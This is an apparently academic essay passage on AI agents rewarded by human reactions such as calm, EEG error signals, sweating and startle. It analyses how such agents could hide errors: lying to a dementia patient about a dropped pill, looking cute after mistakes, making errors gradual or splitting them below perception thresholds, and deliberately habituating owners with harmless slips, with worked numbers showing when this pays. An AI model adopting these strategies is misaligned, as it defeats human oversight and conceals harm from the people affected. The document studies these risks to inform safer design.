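Passengers may want answers as well as comfort. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) showed 17 people videos of ordinary driving, near-crashes and crashes, and told them the car was driving itself. Participants asked more than 300 questions and disputed some of the car's decisions. However, the researchers invited questions after every video, so the study does not show how many people would have asked unprompted.

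An agent cannot ask a passenger after a near miss whether they want to hear about it, because asking would reveal that it happened. It has to ask before the trip whether they want to be told about near misses in general. People other than the passenger may also need to know. Hammami and colleagues distinguish telling a patient about an error from reporting it to the hospital, which needs the reports to improve safety. A car could respect a passenger's wish not to know and still report every near miss to its manufacturer.

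Dementia is a harder case. A woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease asks her care robot when her husband will be home. He died three years ago, but the robot says he will be home soon. The truth would distress her, but she is asking, so she seems to want to know. Under the test, the robot should therefore tell her. But she may forget the answer, ask again and grieve again.

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) gave this story to 169 people. Their approval of the robot's lie averaged 22.7 on a scale from −100 to 100, although opinions varied widely and 93 participants called the lie deceptive. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) describes "therapeutic lying" as lying for the benefit of the person receiving care, not the carer. Its examples include lying to save time on explanations, which shows how easily a lie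 that benefits the carer can be confused with one that benefits the person receiving care.

Suppose the same woman asks whether she has had her medicine, and the robot, which has dropped the pill, says yes. This lie keeps her as calm as the one about her husband, so a reward based only on her calm favors both equally. But this one hides an error that someone could still correct. The test works better here if it also applies to the people who act for her. Her family and doctor might accept the answer about her husband, but they would want to know about the pill. Including them prevents the robot from using her condition to hide its own errors, though it doesn't settle whether the first lie is right, since relatives can be wrong about what she would have wanted.

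### Why a helpful assistant might hide something

The agents in earlier sections hid errors because their reward differed from what people wanted. Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant that shares the person's goals would ever hide anything. In their model, an assistance game, the person and the assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows at the start what earns it. Each may see only part of the world.

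Their definition of observation interference, from the previous section, compares only actions that have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. One view is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first by dropping details or adding noise, but not the reverse. If the reward counts a patient's fear as a harm, covering the needle earns a higher reward than showing it. Because the rewards differ, covering the needle does not count as interference.

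Emmons and colleagues find three reasons why an assistant might interfere for the person's benefit. One is to convey something that only the assistant knows. Suppose a user wants to install one of ten versions of CUDA and can see which are available but not which will work with the other software. The assistant knows this and can remove any versions from the list. Only one of its 1,024 possible actions, removing nothing, leaves the user's view intact. Its best action is to remove exactly the versions that won't work, so that the user can pick any that remain.

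An assistant may also interfere to learn what the person wants. In another example, a user is choosing between two similar computers, and the assistant makes one of them look like a different type. The user's choice then reveals which type they prefer, and the assistant can use this in a later, more important decision. Similarly, a household robot could pretend to fumble a cheap glass to see whether its owner flinched, though few owners would appreciate this.

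The last reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so the user expects it to be worth 4. Emmons and colleagues use the same formula for inconsistent choices as Lang and colleagues, here with β at 1. The user picks the better setting 73 percent of the time when it seems to be worth 1 point more than the other, 98.2 percent when it seems to be worth 4 more and 99.9 percent when it seems to be worth 7 more. The average results are

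manual: ½ × 7 × 0.999 + ½ × 1 × 0.731 ≈ 3.862

summary: 4 × 0.982 ≈ 3.928

The assistant does less than 2 percent better by withholding the manual, because users who know that little is at stake choose more carelessly. This advantage depends on this model of human error, which Emmons and colleagues did not test on people. For users who choose almost at random, providing the manual works at least as well as withholding it.

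Alarm could be a similar reason if it led people to make bad decisions. In the driving simulator, passengers felt more inclined to take over from the car that announced many mistakes than from the vague one, although it was driving correctly. On a real road, they might have been right to take over.

### Whole policies and communication

Hiding a single item can still be part of an informative policy. If the user knows that the assistant removes only the versions that will not work, they learn more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that every assistance game has a best pair of policies, one for the assistant and one for the person, in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere. If a more informative policy with the same effects existed, the assistant could switch to it without loss, because the person could ignore the extra details.

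This result assumes the person knows the assistant's policy and responds to it in the best way. As with the installation logs, real users rarely know a policy that well, and people who make mistakes may still do better with less information.

A communication channel removes some of the reasons to interfere. If the assistant can send unlimited messages, it can say which versions of CUDA will work. If the person can also reply, the assistant can ask about preferences instead of staging choices. Emmons and colleagues caution that messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them. A channel also doesn't help when full information makes people choose worse.

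An agent that can communicate with the observer often doesn't need to conceal anything to avoid causing alarm. A robot nurse can announce the injection and ask whether the patient wants the needle covered. A car can wait until it has stopped safely to describe a near miss, so the passenger doesn't grab the wheel in a panic. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere with what users observe and let users override the interference.

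None of this justifies rewarding an agent for keeping the observer calm. These assistants hide things only when doing so serves the person, but an agent rewarded for calm also gains from hiding its errors to make a worse policy look better, which is called deceptive inflation.

### Reassuring looks

A robot's appearance can also change people's reactions without changing what the robot does. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, tested whether people judge a cute robot more kindly. Fourteen people watched recordings of a robot arm trying to move a soft toy to a target, and pressed one key for praise and another for criticism. They judged two successes and two failures with each of two faces shown on a screen. The cute face had larger, lower eyes, like a baby's.

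Participants rated the cute robot 4.0 out of 5 for cuteness and the plain one 2.8. They gave the cute robot an average of 2.65 positive marks for every negative one, and the plain robot 1.71. This difference was not statistically significant, even on a one-sided test (p = 0.061). The sample was small, participants tended to rate the first robot they saw more highly, and the gripper did not work in some sessions. Participants also gave the marks deliberately, so the study does not show that a cute face reduces involuntary alarm.

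If the effect is real, its importance depends on the task. When marks are +1 or −1, the cute robot's ratio of praise gives an average of 0.45 points per mark, compared with 0.26 for the plain robot's. If every attempt has the same number of steps, raising all scores equally doesn't change which behavior is best. But if the robot can prolong the task, each extra step brings more praise, and the robot may go around in circles instead of finishing. A robot that controls its own face could also learn to look endearing just after an error, which would weaken the penalty for errors. The experiment did not test this because the robots' faces never changed.

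Eggers and colleagues propose a correction to TAMER, a learning method that predicts a person's feedback and chooses the action likely to earn the most praise. Their version scores each user and lowers the score when the user praises an action that earns a poor task reward. If the score drops below a threshold, the system randomly turns some praise into criticism, and does so more often while the score stays low.

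They tried it in a small grid world with holes, a monster and a treasure. When two-thirds of the feedback was positive, the original method never scored above −18 in ten attempts. The new version did better but never rose above zero. With ideal feedback, the two performed identically. The correction's basic weakness is that it needs a task reward to judge the user, while TAMER is meant for situations without one. An error that doesn't affect this reward would also leave the user's score unchanged.

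Reassuring displays can also deceive people. In the study by Rosero and colleagues, another 166 participants read about a robot that complained of sore muscles to bond with its coworkers, although it could feel nothing, and their approval averaged −39.3. Another 161 read about a cleaning robot that secretly filmed a guest, and their approval averaged −74.6. A friendly face on that robot would lower the guest's suspicion when it was justified.

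Designers can avoid this by making a display depend on how well the agent is working. The specific voice in the driving simulator did so, leaving passengers as calm as the vague voice did when the car perceived well and making them more anxious when the car perceived poorly. But a car rewarded for keeping passengers calm would learn to drop such a voice if it could, so designers would have to keep the display outside the agent's control.

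## Acting gradually enough to provoke no reaction

An agent can also make an error in plain view without alarming anyone if it acts gradually enough. Suppose the household robot, while wiping a table, pushes a glass toward the edge. A single 30-centimeter shove would make most owners flinch, but thirty one-centimeter nudges over several minutes may provoke no reaction, even though the glass ends up in the same place.

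Slow movement, gradual onset and splitting are easy to confuse. A slow movement can still end in a sudden error, as when a creeping arm tips a glass over. An error with a gradual onset grows steadily from nothing, as when an arm drifts further and further from its path, and this can happen even if the arm is moving at full speed. Splitting replaces one large error with several small, separate ones that have the same combined result. Evidence that one of these reduces people's reactions does not show that the others do.

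### Sudden onset and startle

The startle reflex, which includes a blink and a jerk of the body, depends on how quickly a stimulus grows as well as how strong it becomes. Rats startle at a sound only if it reaches about 90 decibels within 12 milliseconds. A sound that rises more slowly does not startle them, even if it reaches 140 decibels. Similarly, in an experiment with 60 students, noise that reached full volume in 5 milliseconds caused more blinks and body movements, and larger skin conductance responses, than noise that took 200 milliseconds.

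Gradual onset does not weaken every reaction, however. In *Differentiation between protective reflexes*, Peralta Ramírez, Sánchez Barrera and colleagues (2005) played 105-decibel noise to 100 people. The noise reached full volume either immediately or over 24, 48, 96 or 240 milliseconds. The speed of onset affected blinking, but cardiac defense, a pattern of heart-rate changes that intense noise provokes, appeared at every speed. *Effect of manipulating the risetime of an acoustic stimulus* describes an experiment with the same number of people and onset times, and reports that startle weakened steadily as onset slowed.

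A robot rewarded for avoiding flinches might therefore learn to make its errors more gradual. It might gain less from this if it were rewarded for keeping a person's pulse steady. The comparison is loose because the noises were very loud and even the slowest took only a quarter of a second to reach full volume. A robot can spread an error over minutes, and the heart may not react to such a gradual change either.

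### Small errors and perceptual thresholds

The brain's response to errors depends on their size. In *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds* (2023), Iwane, Sobolewski and colleagues had 16 people steer a cursor to a target with a joystick. In 30 percent of attempts, the cursor suddenly began moving at an angle to the direction the person was steering. The angle was 20, 40 or 60 degrees in the first two sessions, and ranged from 3 to 60 degrees in steps of 3 in the third. Participants could not predict when the cursor would change direction or by how much.

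Larger rotations produced stronger and earlier ErrPs. In a control experiment, the pattern was the same whether people steered or watched a playback, so it probably applies to onlookers too.

In the third session, participants said after each attempt whether they had noticed a rotation. They began to answer "maybe" at about 8 degrees and "yes" at about 12. Their average perceptual threshold, the size of error that a person notices half the time, was the 12-degree figure. Thresholds had a spread of 5 degrees around the average, so a rotation that one person misses may be obvious to another.

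The decoder's output also helped predict each person's threshold (a correlation of 0.60). This is useful for studying perception, but it also means a reward based on such a decoder contains information about what a particular person tends to miss. An agent could exploit that information by trial and error, like the simple program that kept three averages.

The decoder's estimated probability of an error rose roughly in proportion to the rotation up to about 30 degrees and then leveled off. An agent penalized according to this estimate would be penalized little more for a 60-degree error than for a 30-degree one, even if the larger error did far more harm.

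### Errors that grow gradually

Even the smallest of these rotations began abruptly. Amaunam, Sultana and colleagues note in *EEG Correlates of Error-Related Activity During Ballistic Computer Mouse Movements* that most research on ErrPs uses abrupt errors and very few experiments have examined gradual ones.

In one of the exceptions, researchers recorded EEG while people monitored a movement that departed from its expected path either suddenly or gradually. Sudden departures produced the usual brain response. When they averaged the recordings of gradual departures, aligned to the start of each departure, they found no discernible pattern on the scalp. The brain areas that usually respond to errors were still active, though less so.

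People may have noticed the gradual errors even though the pattern is missing. A sudden error gives everyone something to react to at the same moment. With a gradual one, people have to accumulate evidence until they decide that something is wrong, which takes longer on some attempts than on others. In the cursor experiment, the ErrP's negative peak came about 0.25 seconds after the rotation and a positive peak about 0.35 seconds after it. If one reaction starts a tenth of a second later than another, its negative peak coincides with the other's positive peak, and averaging the two partly cancels both.

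The researchers tested this by training a detector on sudden errors and running it continuously over the recordings of gradual ones. It could detect gradual errors and estimate when each reaction had begun. When they realigned the recordings to these estimates, the brain activity came from areas involved in monitoring and controlling behavior, as it does with sudden errors. This analysis included only the gradual errors that the detector found, so it does not show whether people reacted to the rest.

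Whether gradual onset helps an agent therefore depends partly on the decoder. Many of the systems described earlier examine a fixed stretch of EEG after each action. If the robot's arm starts to drift and the owner notices four seconds later, such a system may miss the reaction or attribute it to whatever the arm is doing by then. A continuous decoder is more likely to detect the reaction, but no decoder can detect a reaction to a drift the owner never notices.

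### Splitting one error into several

Decoding continuously is less accurate than decoding at a specified moment. In the second session of the cursor experiment, the decoder ran throughout each attempt and changed the cursor's color whenever it detected an ErrP. It detected 35 percent of 20-degree rotations, 60 percent of 40-degree ones and 72 percent of 60-degree ones, and raised a false alarm in about 5 percent of attempts without a rotation. When Iwane and colleagues specified the exact moment to check, the decoder detected 62, 88 and 94 percent of the rotations.

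The continuous figures can be used to illustrate when splitting would pay. Suppose an agent is going to end up 60 degrees off course and can get there in one step or several. Assume that each step provokes its own reaction, independently of the others, and that the agent would make the same number of movements anyway. Let a(s) be the chance that a step of s degrees causes an alarm, minus the chance of a false alarm. Then n equal steps cause on average

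n × a(60/n)

more alarms than n correct movements would.

| How the agent gets 60 degrees off course | Extra alarms per step | Expected extra alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 60 degrees | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Three steps of 20 degrees | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Eight steps of 7.5 degrees | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Twenty steps of 3 degrees, if nobody notices them | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the 60-degree error into three 20-degree rotations causes more alarms in total. Each rotation is a third of the size but causes almost half as many alarms, because it is still well above most people's threshold. Splitting helps only when alarms fall faster than the size of the step, which seems to happen somewhere below 20 degrees.

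The last two rows are less certain than the first two because Iwane and colleagues did not report continuous detection rates for each small rotation. The figure for eight steps comes from attempts in the third session after which people answered "maybe". The decoder raised an alarm in 12 percent of these, compared with 5 percent of attempts after which people answered "no". The last row assumes that a 3-degree step causes no more alarms than a correct movement. Even if that is wrong, twenty such steps would cause fewer alarms than one large error as long as each added less than 3.3 percentage points to the chance of an alarm.

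Extra movements can also cancel the benefit. If the agent has to make twenty movements instead of one, false alarms alone average about 0.94, more than the 0.72 alarms from a single 60-degree error. Small errors benefit the agent most when it can add them to movements it has to make anyway, such as the strokes needed to wipe a table with a cloth.

The effect of splitting an error also depends on how the reward counts alarms. If training stops at the first alarm, only the chance of causing at least one matters. Over three movements, that chance is 74 percent for one 60-degree error and two correct movements, and 73 percent for three 20-degree errors, so moderate splitting makes almost no difference in this case.

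A designer could also use the decoder's estimated probability directly instead of counting alarms, as in Korea University's robot arm simulations. If that probability rises in proportion to the error up to 30 degrees, ten 3-degree steps lose as much total reward as one 30-degree step, so the agent gains nothing by splitting the movement. But each participant experienced only about six rotations of each size in the third session, too few to show whether this holds for the smallest rotations. If people's brains do not respond to a 3-degree rotation, no reward based on the decoder can penalize it.

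### When small errors add up

The assumption of independent steps is most doubtful when the steps all go in the same direction. An observer who expects the cursor to keep moving as it just did sees only a 3-degree change at each step. An observer who compares its movement with the target sees the deviation grow from 3 degrees to 6, then 9, and reach the average threshold of 12 degrees at the fourth step. In that case, the agent causes alarm when it is only 12 degrees off course, so splitting the error warns the observer earlier.

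Which comparison people make probably depends on whether they have a fixed reference point. The edge of the table is one for the glass, but there may be none for a robot that puts slightly more detergent in the washing machine every week. The cursor experiment does not settle this because its rotations did not build up from one attempt to the next. People might also react less as they get used to small errors, which would make splitting more attractive.

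Looking away can make a gradual error appear sudden. An owner who leaves the room while the glass is in the middle of the table and returns to find it at the edge sees the whole 30-centimeter change at once. An owner who watches continuously is therefore the most likely to miss a gradual error, and comparing the table with a photograph from ten minutes earlier may reveal more than watching for another minute.

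### Robot speed, fear and skin conductance

People generally find fast robots more frightening than slow ones. In *Safe motion planning for human-robot interaction*, Kulić and Croft seated 36 people in front of a robot arm that reached toward them or put something down near them. Each person saw twelve movements in random order, covering every combination of the two tasks, three speeds and two path planners, and rated their anxiety, calm and surprise after each one. The conventional planner only avoided obstacles and headed for the goal, while the safer one also kept the bulk of the arm away from the person and folded the arm so that a collision would be less forceful.

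Kulić (2005), in *Safety for Human-Robot Interaction*, reports that the robot arm's speed correlated strongly with people's anxiety (0.64) and surprise (0.68). At medium and high speeds, people were less anxious and less surprised when the arm used the safer planner. At low speed, their ratings of the two planners did not differ.

The low-speed result could mean that slowness hides a difference in danger. A less worrying explanation is that there is less difference to notice, because a slow arm hits less hard whichever path it takes. Anxiety may also have been so low with both planners that there was little left to reduce. The experiment does not separate these explanations because people rated how they felt rather than how dangerous they thought each path was.

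Bodily measurements show the same pattern as the ratings. In *Assessing Workers' Mental Stress in Hand-over Activities during Human-robot Collaboration*, Lu, Xie and colleagues had a robot hand bottles to eight people at 500 or 1,000 millimeters per second. Skin conductance, scaled relative to each person's highest average, was 0.48 at the lower speed and 0.67 at the higher. They also cite a 2010 experiment by Arai, Kato and Fujita in which faster robot movements raised skin potential, a related electrical measure of sweating. In *Assessment of Mental Stress on Human Operators*, Kato and Arai also found more emotional stress when an industrial robot approached faster or came closer.

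Stopping suddenly, a standard safety measure in emergencies, might also cause stress. In one of Lu and colleagues' conditions, the robot stopped for two seconds on its way to the person. Average skin conductance was 0.65 in this condition and 0.49 in a condition where the robot first drew its arm back toward its base. But the difference between the sudden stop and the same path without a stop was not statistically significant. If sudden stops do raise skin conductance, a robot rewarded for keeping it low could learn to brake gently even when someone puts a hand in its way.

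The equipment can also miss reactions to gradual changes. Skin conductance drifts for reasons unrelated to the robot, so researchers usually remove slow changes before analyzing it. Kulić's system filtered out changes much slower than about two seconds, and Lu and colleagues analyzed only the fast part of the signal. This makes sense for measuring reactions to sudden movements, but if an owner becomes more and more frightened over several minutes, these methods may discard much of the evidence.

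Evidence on mobile robots is thinner. Hanajima, Goto and colleagues (2005), in *A motion rule for human-friendly robots based on electrodermal activity investigations*, proposed that robots should slow down near people, and built a mobile robot that did. Their measurements came from two engineering students who sat in front of a robot arm. Covering the students' eyes or ears reduced their skin responses, though it made the arm no safer. The researchers reasoned that a slower robot would be quieter and less visually striking, but they did not vary the speed.

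*Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots* describes an experiment in which seventeen people encountered four-legged robots in an apartment. Skin and heart measurements indicated more stress when the robots were traveling through the apartment than when they were searching it. The experiment did not test speed separately. Gupta, Shin and colleagues suggest that the searching robots may have caused less stress because they stayed near people longer and became more familiar.

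### Limiting speed to prevent startle

A startled person may jerk a hand into the robot's path, so preventing startle can prevent injuries as well as distress. *Expectable Motion Unit* (Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues, 2021) proposes a speed limit for this purpose. To set it, the researchers had 29 people answer a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm repeatedly moved toward them. Two coders watched videos of the sessions for signs of startle or surprise, such as rapid blinks, twitches and freezing. The researchers then estimated how often people reacted at different speeds and distances, and chose a limit intended to keep the reaction rate below 15 percent.

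The robot moves at the lowest of three speeds:

v = min(v_task, v_injury, v_startle)

Here v_task is the speed the task calls for, v_injury is the highest speed at which a collision should not injure anyone, and v_startle is the new limit. In the test, the startle limit worked out at

v_startle = 0.03 + 1.5d

in meters per second, where d is the distance in meters between the robot's stopping point and the tablet. At 25 centimeters the robot could move at about 0.4 meters per second, and right beside the tablet at only 0.03.

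Eleven people then tested the limit. At distances of 15 centimeters or more, at most 5 percent of approaches caused a reaction. The rate was 13 percent at 10 centimeters, and 14 or 19 percent at 5 centimeters, depending on the coder. When the robot came all the way to the tablet, the rate was between 25 and 50 percent, even though the robot was moving at only 3 centimeters per second. Kirschner and colleagues count this as success at five of the six distances, which is slightly generous given the 19 percent that one coder found at 5 centimeters.

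The limit was also based on the average person. Nertinger, Kirschner and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of robot motion and human factors on users' perceived safety*, expect it to work better for some people than for others, because people differ in what feels safe.

This design uses startle as a limit rather than a reward. The startle limit can slow the robot down but can never let it exceed the injury limit, however calm the person is. The robot also does not learn from people's reactions, so it cannot discover which errors they fail to notice.

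### When slower is safer

An obvious objection is that people should want robots to act gradually. Halving a robot's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, so it hits less hard, and moving slowly also gives people more time to intervene. This argument is strong for collisions, and in many workplaces a robot that learned to slow down near people would have learned the right behavior even if its reward measured only their alarm.

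The argument about intervention depends on people noticing the error, however. Before anyone stops it, an error covers a distance of

distance = speed × (time to notice + time to act)

Slowing a robot arm reduces how far it travels before someone corrects it only if the total time to notice and act grows by a smaller factor than the speed falls. In the cursor experiment, people began to correct a sudden rotation after about 0.3 seconds. In that time, an arm moving at 1 meter per second would travel 30 centimeters, and one moving at half that speed would travel 15. But if an arm drifts off course at 5 centimeters per second and its owner takes ten seconds to notice, it travels at least 50 centimeters, further than the fast arm.

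Slow movements may take longer to notice. Kulić also asked people how much each movement had attracted or held their attention, and their ratings rose with speed (a correlation of 0.45). These ratings don't measure how quickly people would notice an error, but they suggest that slowness can weaken the attention people need in order to intervene. The slow movements in that experiment lasted 20 to 65 seconds, a long time to watch an arm closely, while the fast ones lasted 4 to 10.

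A robot that slowly pushes a glass off a table still breaks it, so a designer has to measure harm as well as the robot's speed and the owner's reactions. If slowing down makes the robot safer, it should break fewer things, hit people less hard or be less far off course when someone stops it. Fewer alarms with the same or greater damage would mean that the robot is only escaping notice.

The timing of the slowdown also matters. A careful robot should slow near the glass whether or not it is about to push it. A robot that slows there only on runs where it pushes the glass may have learned to make its errors too gradual to provoke a reaction. This pattern is not conclusive, because a robot might also slow down when uncertain, and uncertain movements are more likely to go wrong.

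Playing a recording back faster can help separate these explanations. If people who saw nothing wrong at the original speed are alarmed by the faster version, the slowness may have hidden an error from them. But fast movement is alarming in itself, so they would also have to watch correct movements at the same increased speed. The comparison would suggest that slowness had hidden the errors only if people reacted more strongly to the recordings that contain them.

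## Making the observer less responsive

An agent can change what reaches the observer by hiding an error or spreading it out, but it can also make the observer less responsive. Suppose the household robot clatters a plate every few minutes. Its owner looks up the first few times and then stops. When the robot later smashes a dish, the owner may react less than they would have on the first day, so the robot loses less reward.

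Two processes could make an owner react less to a robot over time. One is drift, in which the owner reacts less because they have spent time around the robot, whatever it does. The other is induced habituation, in which the robot clatters more plates than it needs to because training has rewarded it for the owner's later calm. The owner's reactions could decline by the same amount either way, so researchers cannot tell from a record of those reactions whether the robot has learned to cause the decline.

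### Habituation, fatigue, expectation and trust

Habituation is the decline of a response when a stimulus is repeated without consequence. The standard definition, which *Habituation to pain* quotes, excludes declines caused by tired senses or muscles. Researchers distinguish habituation from fatigue by changing the stimulus. If a new sound restores the response, the person could still respond and had only got used to the old sound. Another sign of habituation is dishabituation, in which the old sound provokes a stronger response after the new sound than it did just before it.

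Fatigue can weaken a person's reactions even to events they have not got used to. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained Attention is Associated with Error Processing Impairment*, had one group of men spend an hour pressing a key whenever a number appeared on a screen. These men and a rested group then sorted pictures using four keys. In the tired group, the early part of the brain's response to their own mistakes was smaller. Since the hour of key-pressing was a different task, habituation to sorting mistakes cannot explain the smaller response. A robot could take advantage of fatigue without causing it by leaving its riskiest work until the evening.

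Lowered expectations can look like habituation too. Someone who has seen the robot drop five spoons half expects a sixth and is less surprised by it. But expectations can change without repetition, so a warning that the robot is faulty might weaken the owner's reaction even to the first dropped spoon.

An owner who trusts the robot too much doesn't expect errors and may react strongly to one they see. But people who trust a machine also tend to accept its output without checking it (automation bias), so they may see fewer of its errors. An agent could exploit this without making any slips, by working well until the owner stops watching.

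### Sweating and startle

Skin conductance habituates quickly. Barry, Steiner-Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of interstimulus interval and significance on electrodermal and central measures*, played people ten identical tones, then a different tone, then the original again. Skin conductance responses shrank over the first ten tones, recovered at the different tone, and were larger at the twelfth tone than at the tenth, which is the full pattern that defines habituation.

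The responses shrank faster when the tones came 5 to 7 seconds apart than when they came 13 to 15 seconds apart. When people had to pay attention to the tones by counting them, their responses started larger but fell more steeply. A robot's owner might therefore habituate even while watching carefully.

Barry and colleagues also recorded EEG and separated the brain's later response to the tones, from about a quarter of a second to a second afterwards, into five components. Some shrank with repetition and some recovered at the changed tone, but none showed dishabituation. A reward based on sweating may therefore be more prone to habituation than one based on brain responses, although the study measured responses to tones, not errors.

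Startle can decline even more. In *Evidence for Increased High Alpha Intermuscular Coherence* (Holliger, Zipser-Mohammadzada and colleagues, 2026), ten people heard 40 very loud sounds at unpredictable times, in four blocks of ten. Their neck muscles showed a startle response to 56 percent of the sounds in the first block and 13 percent in the last, despite five-minute breaks between blocks. Drowsiness may have contributed to the decline. The researchers were studying how the brain drives muscles and did not try a different sound, which could have helped test for this.

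*Anxiety and initial value dependence in startle habituation* reports that startle usually declines most steeply within the first two to ten repetitions, and attributes the decline to weaker signals from the sensory neurons that feed the startle center in the brainstem. If that explanation is right, an owner could stop flinching without concluding that the robot is safe.

A habituated response also recovers at least partly when the stimulus stops, which limits what an agent can gain. But *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* lists another standard finding that helps the agent: after several rounds of repetition and recovery, the response declines faster. If an owner's alarm recovers overnight, it may fade more quickly the next morning.

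Habituation can also be tied to a place. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that a response can return when the same stimulus occurs somewhere new, although little of that evidence comes from people. If the effect holds for people's reactions to robots, an owner who ignores a robot's clattering in the kitchen might still jump at it in the nursery.

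### Conflicting evidence from the brain

Evidence on the brain's responses to errors is less consistent. In *Learning From the Slips of Others*, de Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018) analyzed EEG from 19 people as they watched four computer algorithms report which way an arrow was pointing. Two of the algorithms were right 90 percent of the time and the other two 60 percent. Participants occasionally had to say whether the last answer was correct, which kept them watching.

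In *Error, rather than its probability, elicits specific electrocortical signatures* (Pezzetta, Nicolardi and Tidoni, 2018), 25 young adults in virtual reality watched an arm, seen as if it were their own, reach for a glass. The arm missed more often than it succeeded, so surprise at a rare event could not explain their response to the misses.

Yasuhara and Nambu (2025), in *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, followed people over a session instead of varying how often errors occurred. Participants tried to move a cursor by imagining hand movements, and it went the wrong way 30 percent of the time. Thirteen of them did this task at both the start and the end of the session, and encountered about 70 further errors during other tasks in between.

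| Comparison | Early response to errors | Late response to errors |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms wrong 10% or 40% of the time | No reliable difference | 6.29 or 3.61 microvolts |
| Errors more common than correct actions | Still present | Still present |
| First or last session with the cursor | 224 or 196 milliseconds after the cursor moved; no reliable change in size | No reliable change in size or timing |

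The first two results are compatible because Pezzetta and colleagues showed that the response survives when errors are common, but did not show that it stays the same size. Their result is harder to reconcile with the experiment by Wang, Tang and colleagues described earlier, in which the early response no longer distinguished errors from correct answers when most answers were wrong. The difference may arise because people care more about an arm that seems to be their own than about a stranger's answers.

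The smaller late response to the unreliable algorithms seems to reflect lowered expectations more than habituation. De Visser and colleagues also explain it this way, since rare errors stand out. Participants watched each algorithm in three rounds of 160 answers, and repetition alone had little lasting effect. The late response averaged 5.56 microvolts in the first round, 4.37 in the second and 4.92 in the third. Only the drop from the first to the second was statistically significant.

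These figures also suggest that lowering people's expectations by making more errors would usually be a bad bargain. If an agent lost reward in proportion to the late response, averaged over errors and correct answers, the reliable algorithms would lose 0.81 units per answer:

0.1 × 6.29 + 0.9 × 0.20 ≈ 0.81

The unreliable ones would lose 2.18. Each of their errors provoked a 43 percent smaller response, but they made four times as many errors, and their correct answers provoked a larger response.

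Yasuhara and Nambu found that the response came sooner in the last session and call this habituation, a looser use of the word because the response did not reliably shrink. Their decoder was also about as accurate at the end (70 percent) as at the start (69 percent). The early response did fall from 4.49 to 3.60 microvolts on average, and an experiment with 13 people could easily fail to confirm a real decline of that size. So an ErrP-based reward may keep working for an hour or two, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would still work after a month with the same robot.

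### When slips pay

An invented example shows when an agent would gain by dulling the observer's reactions. Let the owner's sensitivity start at 1. Each harmless slip, such as clattering a plate, costs the robot alarm equal to the owner's current sensitivity and then cuts that sensitivity by 10 percent. The total cost of n slips is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ = 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

Ten slips therefore lose the robot about 6.5 points and lower the sensitivity to 0.35. If the robot then makes a serious error that would have lost it 12 points at full sensitivity, it loses 4.2 instead, which is 7.8 fewer. The robot scores 1.3 points higher overall by making ten extra mistakes, even though the serious error does as much damage as before.

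Every one of these slips pays for itself. When the sensitivity is s, a slip costs s and takes 0.1 × 12 × s, or 1.2s, off the later penalty. Because s appears on both sides, slipping is worthwhile however dull the owner already is. More generally, if each slip removes a fraction d of the sensitivity and an error with penalty P follows k steps later, the slip pays when

γᵏ × d × P > 1

where γ is the discount factor. The table shows what ten slips are worth if the serious error comes immediately after them, with all values discounted to the time of the first slip.

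| Discount factor | Cost of ten slips | Saving on the error | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 5.5 | 4.7 | −0.8 |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 2.7 | −1.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, ten slips lose the agent more reward than they save, but a single slip just before the error still gives a net gain, since it loses 1 and saves 1.08. Below about 0.83, no slip gives a net gain. With a discount factor of 0, the agent is a one-step learner, meaning it considers only the next reward. It counts the loss from the slip but not the later saving, so it gains nothing by dulling the owner's reactions.

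Even at a discount factor of 0.99, the ten slips no longer give the agent a net benefit if the serious error comes more than 21 steps after the first slip. The agent also can't learn that the slips help if each training session ends before the serious error or the owner starts every session fresh, because it will never experience the benefit.

A one-step learner can still take advantage of drift. In the earlier example, cracking a glass in full view carried a penalty of 12 points for alarm, and going around it carried a penalty of 4. Once the owner's sensitivity falls below a third of its original level, cracking the glass carries the smaller penalty. If sensitivity drops 10 percent with each exposure, that takes eleven exposures. The robot's ordinary clatter could cause this drop, and the robot would then switch to cracking glasses without having planned anything.

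For an agent with a longer horizon, the number of later errors matters most. A robot loses 4 points by going around a glass, so it should not give up 6.5 on slips to crack just one. But after 15 slips, which lose it 7.9 points in total, the owner's sensitivity is 0.21 and the robot loses only 2.5 points for each cracked glass. If it has at least six glasses to clear and does not discount, it loses fewer points by slipping first and cracking them all. Leaving out the owner's distress, the true value is −60 for cracking six glasses and −24 for going around them.

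The incentive to make slips is weaker if the observer recovers some sensitivity before the serious error. If a fraction q of the lost sensitivity is still missing by then, the slips reduce the penalty for that error by only 7.8q. For one error with a penalty of 12 and no discounting, slips lower the total penalty only if q is above 0.83. With five such errors to come, they lower it if q is above 0.17, even ignoring any habituation to the errors themselves. A robot that works in the same house every day has many later errors whose reduced penalties can offset the penalty for the slips.

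All of this assumes that slips make people calmer. Repetition can also make people more reactive, an effect called sensitization. If the clattering made the owner jumpier, each slip would bring the robot a larger penalty than the last and raise the penalty for a serious error, so the reward would discourage slips.

### Rewards that the agent can influence

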